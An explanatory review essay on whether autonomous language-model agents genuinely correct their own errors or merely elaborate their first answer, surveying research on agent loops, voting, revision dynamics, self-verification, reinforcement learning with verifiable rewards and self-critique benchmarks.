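# Do autonomous AI agents correct themselves or elaborate their first answer?

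## The claim and what would test it

An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop. The model picks an action, such as searching the web or running a program. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks again until it stops. Some agents write software this way, and others run research projects for days. A single-turn answer is a plain chatbot reply to one prompt, without tools, later messages or a second attempt.

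People pay for agents partly because they expect a system with time and freedom to catch its own mistakes. Self-correction means that the system replaces a wrong answer, method or assumption with a better one without anyone pointing out the error. A sceptic can reply that the same model writes every step, so if its first answer is wrong, hours of further text may only add analysis and caveats to it. That would be elaboration, which adds detail and polish but leaves the answer, method and assumptions unchanged.

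The strong form of the sceptic's claim is that an agent without oversight always reaches the same result a single prompt would have produced. The weak form is that the agent tends towards that result but sometimes reaches a different one. One solid counterexample would refute the strong form. The weak form is more plausible but harder to test, because testing it requires measuring how strong the tendency is and when agents overcome it.

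Nothing in the design of a loop makes the strong form of the claim true. *FlowSteer* (2026) gives a short argument for this. A system that may take many turns can always stop after the first, so its best strategy can't be worse than the best single-turn strategy. But a real model may follow a much poorer strategy than the best one available. The argument also establishes a strict improvement only if feedback is informative and errors can be repaired, which is roughly what the sceptic doubts.

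### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities at each step: P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × …, where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different answers. If you send it a thousand times, the share of runs that give each answer approximates the model's answer distribution, and an answer with a large share is a high-probability answer.

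The most probable wording need not express the most probable answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, discuss a quiz question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only listed option that makes sense, but much of a model's probability goes to "Bathtub", an equally good answer that isn't listed. They also report that GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" first when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A.", a rarer name for the same country.

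The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings that mean the same thing and compare the totals, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) sets out formally. The paper also shows that alternative wordings cannot change which listed option has the highest total if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the total also includes every chain of reasoning that leads to the same answer.

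### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The scaffold (the software around the model) builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder, or a final message with no tool call, which ends the loop. After a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. Because the prompt keeps growing, Codex eventually replaces the accumulated record with a shorter stand-in.

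*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) puts the loop in one line:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here Cₜ is the context the model reads at step t, aₜ is the action it chooses, oₜ is the observation that comes back, and ⊕ means "append". At step 1 the model is answering the user's prompt, but by step 200 it is continuing a transcript of its own earlier choices and the tools' results, so its probabilities are no longer those of the single-turn answer distribution. Whether this changes its final answer depends on the relative influence of its own text (a), which may keep it on its first idea, and the observations (o), which may lead it to change that idea.

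### Answer, method and range

"Ends in the same place" can mean at least three things, and an agent may stand still in one respect while moving in another.

The most obvious thing an agent can keep from its first attempt is the final answer, such as a number or a diagnosis. It can also keep the method and the assumptions behind it. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that spent days training language models. Within the first hour, all four had picked the same public corpus of reasoning traces as their main source of training data. They looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets. At hour 36, one agent recorded that every model the team had fine-tuned relied on that corpus, and it started a new line of models from other data, but the team's attempts to diversify failed. Their output changed constantly, but they kept the same recipe, and by the fourth day all four were refining variants of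 one model.

The third thing to examine is the range of ideas. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real research problems, found methods with quite different names that did nearly the same thing. On one task, all the proposals, including MADER, ASC, DMFCA and CORA, relied on entropy minimisation, a way of pushing a model towards confident outputs. An agent can also explore a narrow range of ideas within each run but a wide range across runs. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming task, and the runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. When they mapped the submissions by similarity of approach, each run mostly stayed in its own neighbourhood, which they call an idea basin.

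Some of this behavior may come from the scaffold rather than the model. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that kept working where it had recently had success and never proposed other directions listed in its brief, such as ensembles and knowledge distillation. Its workflow allowed only one working copy and one change at a time, and discarded any change that didn't raise the score, which makes the process a greedy local search with any model. The paper offers this explanation as a hypothesis, without a controlled comparison.

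### Two meanings of "without oversight"

An agent can lack oversight because no person reviews the run, or because the model receives no outside signal during it. An outside signal is any information the model did not generate, such as a test result, a measurement, a retrieved document or a person's comment. A coding agent that works overnight has no reviewer, but it receives an outside signal every time it runs its code and gets the result. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* treats the two separately. It describes getting "ground truth" from the environment at each step as crucial, and says agents can pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they are stuck.

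The strong claim is fairly modest when applied to a model that rereads its own essay with no tools and no reader, but very bold when applied to an agent with a compiler. Evidence for the first case doesn't carry over to the second, and much of the doubt about self-correction concerns the first. For example, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, lists among the field's main critical findings that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning "without external grounding".

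Feedback signals also differ in how much information they give. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets models revise failed attempts after receiving a bare verdict, the details of the failed tests, or a written critique. The critique sometimes comes from a critic who has seen the grading rubric and sometimes from the same model that wrote the attempt. Even with self-critique, the model can infer that its attempt failed, because it is asked to revise only after a failure. An experiment on reflection without external feedback has to prompt for revision whether or not the first answer was right.

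A signal can also miss an important mistake. Passing tests show only that code does what the tests check, and Anthropic's guide still calls for human review of whether a solution fits the wider system. An agent may get hundreds of accurate signals about its code but none about whether it is solving the right problem.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a certain question with A 60% of the time, B 25% of the time, and something else 15% of the time. B is correct, so a single prompt succeeds one time in four.

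One way to use more computation is to sample many answers and return the most common one, but here that lowers accuracy. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its underlying probability, so A wins. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this with the law of large numbers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that with K samples, m possible answers and a gap γ between the top two probabilities, the vote returns the most probable answer with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2). Here γ is 0.35. If the stray 15% splits evenly among three answers, a vote over a hundred samples returns A at least 99% of the time, so a model that was right on a quarter of its single tries is now right at most 1% of the time.

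Another way is to draw ten samples and check them. The chance that at least one of n independent samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 94% for p = 0.25 and n = 10, so a check that recognised B would usually find it. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude more generally in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer, since generating one is comparatively easy. They also show that the formula is an upper bound when samples are correlated. If B came up half the time in half of all sessions and never in the others, its average share would still be 25%, but ten samples from one session would contain it only about 50% of the time.

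A loop that only elaborates draws one answer and builds on it, so across many runs it ends with A 60% of the time, B 25% and other answers 15%, each at the end of a long report.

The strong claim, that a loop goes "back to the single-turn answer", is ambiguous. The loop could drift towards the model's favourite answer, in which case nearly every run would end there and separate runs would agree more than single prompts do. Or it could keep its first draw, in which case separate runs would disagree exactly as much as single prompts do. Only repeated runs can distinguish the two. The scattered basins that Cai and colleagues found look more like the second, though their baselines were other long runs rather than single prompts.

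The figure of 25% for B is generous. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 responses per question from each of three open models on 150 competition-mathematics questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 responses was right in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, a right answer was present only 43% of the time. In the other 57%, even a perfect judge could not find a right answer among the existing samples, so the correction has to come from fresh attempts or an outside source.

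### Four transitions

To see what revision did, one compares correctness before and after. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sorts every case into four transitions:

| First answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | the agent kept a correct answer |
| right | wrong | revision did harm |
| wrong | right | revision repaired an error |
| wrong | wrong | the error survived, perhaps in a new form |

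An agent should keep the single-turn answer when that answer is correct, so raw agreement between agents and single prompts proves little. The most informative cases are those where the first answer was wrong. Cases where it was right show how often the agent replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The last row also needs to be split by whether the agent kept the same wrong answer or gave a different one, since switching between wrong answers doesn't change accuracy but does count against the claim that the agent never changes its answer.

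Zhang defines the harm rate as the share of initially right answers that revision breaks, and the recovery rate as the share of initially wrong ones that it repairs. The change in accuracy is then

Δ = (1 − Acc₀) × recovery rate − Acc₀ × harm rate,

where Acc₀ is the accuracy of the first answers. Take a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 5%. A model that starts at 50% gains 12.5 points, while one that starts at 90% loses 1.5 with exactly the same habits, because it has so many more right answers to break.

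A small net change in the number of right answers can come from many corrections and new errors that nearly cancel out, or from none of either. In one of Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers and changed 159 right ones to wrong. In another, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, and no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The procedure in that test kept the earlier answer unless the model called for a change, and for 432 questions it did so without the model explicitly deciding to keep the answer.

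### Comparison at equal cost

An agent that scores higher after reflecting on its work has also used more computation, which alone tends to raise accuracy. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) gives the example of Self-Refine, in which the model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls to the model, so the fair comparison is with a vote among seven independent attempts.

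Mirzaei runs this control carefully, counting every token a method generates, including critiques. He draws 16 independent solutions per question, uses them to calculate voting's accuracy and token use at each sample size, and compares each method with voting at the same number of tokens. None of his methods reliably beat voting. He also noticed that Reflexion, which retries only when the model marks its own answer wrong, never retried on his smallest model, because that model marked all its answers right. Reflexion was then just a single attempt, and it scored well because it used few tokens.

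Long projects rarely produce answers one can tally, but the control still works when the results can be scored. Cai and colleagues compared one agent on a full budget with the best of four agents on a quarter of the budget each. Over 13 tasks, the single long run averaged 0.47 on a normalised scale and the best of four averaged 0.54, so four fresh starts helped slightly more than one agent's chance to read its own history. When they periodically branched the long run and cleared its chat history but kept its files, the average rose to 0.78, so the accumulated work clearly helped.

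Revision can outperform independent sampling when the model receives outside feedback. On a set of domain-reasoning tasks, Yen and colleagues found that independent sampling solved at most about 14%, while revision after feedback reached 50%. The revising model had information that the independent attempts lacked, so this comparison measures how much feedback helps a model that can use it and provides little evidence about reflection alone. The two approaches can also be combined. The method in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) revises each of several sampled answers and then votes, so that a one-off harmful change is outvoted.

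### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments in which a model critiques its own answer with no new information best isolate the effect of reflection, but they mostly use short questions with known answers. Simulations in which models talk only to themselves or to each other show where they drift without outside input. Both provide little evidence about agents that get feedback from a tool such as a compiler.

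One test is to change what the agent sees. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) changes only the returned observation and keeps the prompt, available actions, step budget and decoding settings fixed, so any difference in outcome must come from the observation. Another test is to change who judges progress, which shows whether an agent fails to find better work or finds it but fails to recognise it.

Logs of scientific agents can show that contrary evidence arrived and had no effect on the next step, but they can't show what would have happened with a different scaffold. Long projects that experts review afterwards come closest to real use, but there are few of them. Without a record of single-turn answers to the same question, a reviewer can judge the work poor but can't establish that it returned to its starting point. Training experiments can help show whether the habit of elaborating a first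 answer is permanent. If practice at revising changes the habit, then a loop doesn't inevitably produce it. Success on tasks that one answer rarely solves can refute the strong claim, but it doesn't show whether the agent corrected itself, searched widely, or used a good test suite to decide when to stop.

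## Theoretical reasons for and against convergence

### Information and computation

Take an agent with no tools, no files and no reader. Everything it writes comes from the prompt, the model's weights (the numbers that training left behind) and the random draws that pick each token. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what such a loop can achieve. Let W be some fact about the world, M the prompt and weights together, and Y whatever the loop writes. Then

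I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. However long the loop runs, its output can't carry more information about the world than the prompt and weights already held. A model that has never seen last night's football score may guess it, but no amount of reflection will make the guess reliable.

This limit is less restrictive than it sounds. The product of two eight-digit numbers follows entirely from the numbers, so by this measure working it out adds nothing, but a reader still has to do the multiplication to know the answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from this puzzle in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and argue that a model that improves without feedback is extracting knowledge already present but hard to reach, so the gain comes from computation.

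| More computation can be enough | The loop needs something from outside |
|---|---|
| multiplying two long numbers | last night's football score |
| proving a theorem from stated axioms | the result of an experiment nobody has run |
| completing a Sudoku grid | which of two date formats the user meant |
| finding two passages in a report that contradict each other | whether a source quoted from memory really contains the quotation |

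If a model learned the wrong melting point for a compound during training, rereading its answer helps only when something else it knows contradicts that figure.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the computational half can matter. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers, then asked for the sum of a list of words, so the prompt contained every fact needed. When models had to answer immediately, even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 failed on lists of more than six words. When models could reason in writing first, DeepSeek-R1 handled over 100 words and GPT-5 handled 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy. Voting among parallel attempts helped only a little, so most of the gain came from doing steps in sequence. Because all of this happened within a single reply, a reasoning model's single-turn answer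 already includes much of the benefit, and a loop adds only what that reply had no room for or left undone.

The information argument therefore supports the sceptic only when answering a question requires facts the agent lacks. Even then, it implies a limit on how often the loop can be right, not that the loop will repeat its first answer.

### Repeated revision as a transition model

A little algebra shows what happens when a model revises again and again. Let p be the share of questions it currently answers correctly. In each round, a right answer survives with probability k, and the model fixes a wrong one with probability c. The next accuracy is

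p′ = k·p + c·(1 − p).

In the terms of the previous section, k is one minus the harm rate and c is the recovery rate. Accuracy stops changing when p′ = p, which gives p(1 − k + c) = c, so the limit is

p* = c / (1 − k + c).

Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation gives p′ − p* = (k − c)(p − p*). Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by k − c.

If a model keeps 95% of its correct answers in each round of revision (k = 0.95) and corrects 10% of its wrong ones (c = 0.10), its accuracy converges to 0.10/0.15, or about 67%, whatever its starting accuracy. A model that starts at 60% rises to 61% after one round, because it keeps 57 points and gains 4. A model that starts at 80% falls to 78%, because it keeps 76 and gains 2. After ten rounds, they are at about 65% and 69%.

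The sceptic's claim corresponds to two special cases. If k = 1 and c = 0, no answer changes between right and wrong, so accuracy stays constant. If the model ignores its earlier answer and draws a new one from the answer distribution, k and c both equal the single-turn accuracy p₀, and accuracy remains p₀ after every round. The difference k − c therefore measures how strongly the current answer influences the next one. Revision ends above single-turn accuracy when the first round changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the algebra can't determine whether a real model meets that condition.

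Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight language models and eight datasets. They estimated k and c from one round of revision and used them to predict an accuracy curve, which closely matched the results of five actual rounds. They also chose the first answers given to Llama3-8B-Instruct so that its starting accuracy was 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and its accuracy always approached the same final value. When they gave the model a perfect checker, which sets k to 1, accuracy approached 100%.

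The derivation assumes that k and c stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but their setup favoured that result because the model was given only its latest answer and the question again. An agent usually has a long record of earlier attempts in its context, which could change both rates.

Differences between questions can also break the assumption. Suppose all the answers in a set start out wrong. In each round, the model has a 20% chance of fixing each answer in one half of the set and no chance of fixing those in the other half, and right answers always stay right. In the first round c is 10%. By the eleventh it has fallen to about 2%, because most of the remaining errors are ones the model can't fix. A forecast based on the first round would put accuracy at 65% after ten rounds and eventually at 100%, but the true figures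 are 45% and 50%. Most agents work on multi-step reasoning tasks and revise with outside feedback, and Yang and colleagues leave both conditions to later work.

### How earlier text affects later text

Language models learn in training to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a transcript full of mistakes may contain more mistakes. This tendency of earlier output in the context to make similar output more likely is called self-conditioning.

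Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They had models keep a running sum, looking up and adding the value of one more word each turn. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, which could have happened because the context was getting longer. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy at that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models coped better with long contexts but remained vulnerable to errors in their history.

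Each turn of the experiment posed a new addition, and the graders checked whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. The results therefore don't prove that agents stick with their first answer. A model with near-perfect accuracy on the first step got worse on later ones. If anything, this suggests that a loop ends up less accurate than a single turn, which counts against the strong claim.

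Reasoning models did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the task right. They also suggest that the models may have approached each turn afresh because the setup removed their earlier reasoning from the context. Consistent with this, the models' reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. For models without thinking, clearing old history also helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

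The size of the effect seems to depend on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which used Qwen3 models of the same sizes, reports that a counter still worked where the running sum failed, because the counter only required adding one each time. Self-conditioning is therefore a risk for agents, but both training and the scaffold can reduce it, and it is no reason to expect every loop to converge.

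### Sharpening

A different mechanism could make a model converge on its favourite answer. Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses it already rates highly. The rating, which they call a self-reward, comes from the model alone. It could be the model's verdict as a judge or simply the log-probability it assigns to the response. In one version of sharpening, the model writes N responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and then trains on the ones it kept. Another uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The ideal result of that training is

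π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r(y | x)/β),

where π is the original model, r is the self-reward, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If r is the log-probability, this raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to one.

In the earlier example, A has 60%, the correct answer B has 25%, and three other answers have 5% each. Suppose each answer is a single response. With β = 1, the formula squares the probabilities, which after rescaling gives A 84% and B about 15%. With β = ½, it cubes them, which gives A 93% and B 7%. The model becomes more consistent but less accurate. If B had been the most likely answer at the start, the same procedure would have raised accuracy just as quickly.

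Sharpening therefore helps when the model rates better responses higher, which is often the case, according to Huang and colleagues. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. On a mathematics benchmark, one small model assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones.

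The response a model scores highest may be one it rarely produces from a single prompt. Finding the most probable complete response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every input, and choosing the most likely token at each step can miss it. A loop that searches for the highest-scoring response can therefore reach an answer that the first reply missed, without any outside signal. When such a loop is used for self-training, it also changes the model's weights. An ordinary agent's weights stay fixed during a run, so it can reach higher-scoring answers only by choosing among its outputs.

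### When checking is easier than answering

The best theoretical argument for self-correction is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Filling in a hard Sudoku can take a long search, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits. A model that recognises bad work more reliably than it produces good work could reject its failures and try again.

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out how accurate the checker has to be. In their simplified problem, an answer takes n correct steps in a row. From a correct position, the model proposes a good step with probability μ. It then checks the proposal, rejecting good steps at rate e₋ and accepting bad ones at rate e₊. After a rejection it tries the same step again, and after accepting a bad step it can no longer reach the right answer.

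On each attempt, the model accepts a good step with probability μ(1 − e₋) and a bad one with probability (1 − μ)e₊. Otherwise it retries. With unlimited retries, the chance that the step it finally accepts is good is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

This exceeds μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ < 1. A checker that tosses a coin has error rates that add up to 1, so any checker better than chance improves the result. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves a 20-step problem about 12% of the time without checking. With a poor checker that rejects 20% of good steps and accepts 40% of bad ones, it succeeds about 34% of the time, and a successful run takes an average of 26 attempted steps instead of 20.

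For an agent checking its own work, this result depends heavily on which errors the checker misses. In the example with answers A and B, the same poor checker with unlimited retries raises the share of B, the right answer, from 25% to 40%. But a model that writes A 60% of the time may also tend to accept A when it checks it. Suppose it accepts A 90% of the time and the other wrong answers 40% of the time. It then accepts 80% of wrong answers overall, so the two error rates add up to exactly 1 and B stays at 25%. A checker can be quite good at spotting unusual mistakes and still rarely catch the model's most common one.

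The theorem also leaves out self-conditioning. After a rejection, the model in the proof returns to exactly the same state, whereas an agent normally keeps the failed attempt in its transcript. Yu and colleagues extend the analysis to the case where a rejection is a sign that the model doesn't understand the current state, and the condition on wrongly rejected steps is stricter in that case. They also define reflection narrowly, as rejecting a step and drawing another. Rewriting a wrong step into a right one was too hard for their models to learn usefully.

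Those models were tiny, with 1 to 16 million parameters, and learned only long multiplication and Sudoku. Reflection improved accuracy on hard problems for the 4-million and 16-million models, though not reliably for the smallest. The best Sudoku model matched OpenAI's o3-mini. Returning to earlier steps helped with Sudoku, where a bad grid often breaks a visible rule, but not with multiplication, where finding an error means redoing the calculation. However, all the models had learned to check from examples labelled by an expert program, so their skill at checking came from an outside signal even though they received none while solving a problem.

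Reinforcement learning then made the models more accurate but not better at checking steps overall. They rejected fewer good steps but accepted more bad ones. Rejecting good steps uses up extra attempts, which hurts when the budget is limited, so training favoured more lenient checking.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In most of the arguments so far, the model's abilities are fixed. But developers train models for reasoning and agent work with reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about what that training adds. In the usual method for mathematics and code, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If RLVR only shifts probability among answers the starting model could already give, those answers limit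 what the trained model can find.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@k is ordinary accuracy at k = 1, and at large k it approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all. The paper compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with k reaching the hundreds and sometimes higher.

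The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before RLVR than after it, with 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On a set of competition problems, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

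With enough attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one dataset, the original model had solved 25 of these problems, and 24 had at least one valid chain of reasoning. Programming problems are also hard to pass by guessing. Their evidence that the original model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions is weaker, because they compared probabilities on only two problems.

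Even if their result is entirely right, the strong claim about agents wouldn't follow, because pass@k shows that some of the model's less likely answers are correct, and a loop with a good enough checker could find them. Their result would rule out the claim that RLVR creates solutions the original model had practically no chance of producing.

One reply, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), reports that the outcome depends on the task and the model. On logic puzzles that are probably rarer in the original training data, RLVR increased the range of problems the model could solve. On competition mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model showed the crossover, but a 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original version throughout. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

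The training runs may also have been too short, a possibility Yue and colleagues left open. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a run that seemed to have levelled off. After 2,000 more steps, the model's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under a lenient grader that largely discounted formatting. The gain looks like better reasoning, but it doesn't establish that training widened the range of problems the model could solve. In a separate test on 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, the original model solved every one within 64 attempts.

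Longer training can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes through the same problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, its average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the estimated chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute this to RLVR training mostly on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on fewer solutions.

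A falling total can therefore hide gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, while a larger number of others were no longer solved. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence against a fixed ceiling, though the original model might have solved some of the problems it failed if given more than 256 attempts.

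By 2026 the disagreement over single-turn reasoning had narrowed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that standard training endangers the model's ability to solve problems it originally solved only occasionally, and recommends leaving its answers to those problems alone. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit raised both accuracy and pass@256. Because the guidance came from outside the model, this fits Yue and colleagues' finding about learning from a stronger model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes a model's outputs without reshaping how it internally represents arithmetic errors. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics seems mostly to make existing solutions more likely, and whether it also adds new ones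 depends on the problems, the model and the training method.

### Why the answer may differ for agents

Yue and colleagues suggested that training with several rounds of interaction might give a different result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. Some questions required two searches, with the first result supplying the search term for the second. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that the original couldn't and failed one that the original had solved. On mathematics without tools, which the training didn't include, it gained three and lost three.

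Those are small numbers. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. A question the original model solves in 1% of attempts also has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. The agent also gained five and lost one on another set of search questions, so the pattern is suggestive but needs a larger test.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage on four benchmarks that included programming, database queries and navigation. The trained agents stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew. But their individual decisions were no better. When both versions faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better next action in only 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of navigation cases.

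The way probabilities multiply over a long task helps explain how an agent can improve without learning any new actions. If a task needs 50 good actions in a row and a model chooses well 80% of the time, it finishes about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95%, it finishes about once in 13. The original model could already have chosen each of those actions, but a few hundred attempts would almost certainly not have included a complete success. For long tasks, whether an ability looks new or just more likely than before therefore depends partly on how many attempts the tester can run. In the agents that Zhu and colleagues studied, however, some actions improved more than others.

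The trained model's advantage was concentrated after mistakes. The researchers inserted a wrong action and let both the trained and original models continue. The trained model then chose the better next action about two-thirds of the time on both tasks. It succeeded in 38.5% of the programming cases, against 22.9% for the original, and in 51.3% of the navigation cases, against 38.6%. In terms of the transition model, training had raised c, the chance of repairing an error, without improving the average decision. The agents received a response from their environment after every action, and the advantage also depended on their having enough turns. Under tight turn limits it shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better.

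## Experiments on self-critique without new information

Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues) and Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues), made it common to ask a model to criticise its own work. In Reflexion, the model writes notes about a failed attempt and reads them before trying again. Both papers reported gains. Later that year, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that reported gains often depended on outside information. Experimenters had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, so it revised only wrong answers. Without that information, the model's accuracy on reasoning tasks did not improve and sometimes fell.

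### Asking a model to criticise its answer

Whether prompted critique seems to work depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built the CorrectBench benchmark from seven datasets covering common sense, mathematics and programming, and tested methods on about 100 questions from each. The models ranged from LLaMA 3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the models' average accuracy with a plain prompt, in percent, and the change in percentage points with Self-Refine and two versions of Reflexion.

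| Dataset | Plain prompt | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 80.8 | +4.7 | −11.2 | +7.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0 | +1.1 | −16.1 | +2.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6 | +22.1 | +0.7 | +8.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | +5.3 | −18.8 | +3.4 |
| AQUA | 61.2 | +8.2 | −12.9 | +7.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.1 | +6.7 | −10.1 | +6.2 |

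Reflexion raised accuracy on all six datasets when it had external tools and lowered it on five of them when it didn't. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models got stuck repeating wrong answers. But repetition alone would leave accuracy unchanged, so the version without tools must also have made worse first attempts or changed right answers to wrong ones.

Self-Refine improved scores in every test without using tools, which looks like good evidence for self-correction, but its largest gain, on GPQA, is less convincing. GPQA questions normally offer four options, so guessing would score about 25%, yet the plain prompt averaged 18.6% and three of the models scored below 10%. Scores below chance suggest that some answers failed for reasons other than bad reasoning, such as their format, which a second pass could fix.

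Tie and colleagues also tested how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers on three hard datasets changed under chain-of-verification, in which the model writes and answers checking questions about its draft. The method corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. These rates are evidence against the idea that a model is stuck with its first answer. They don't establish that the critique caused the corrections, because a fresh attempt at a question the model got wrong will also sometimes succeed. The study doesn't compare methods using the same number of tokens, and on MATH chain-of-verification used about two and a half times as many as the plain prompt.

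Mirzaei made that comparison for small models, testing seven methods on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and four of the seven on a 7-billion-parameter model. He compared each method with majority voting using the same number of tokens on two mathematics benchmarks of 150 questions each, for 36 comparisons in all. No method did significantly better than voting in any of them. In ten, the method did significantly worse, and in all ten the model judged or rewrote its own work. Only two of the ten differences stayed significant after a correction for all 36 tests, so the general pattern is more secure than any single result.

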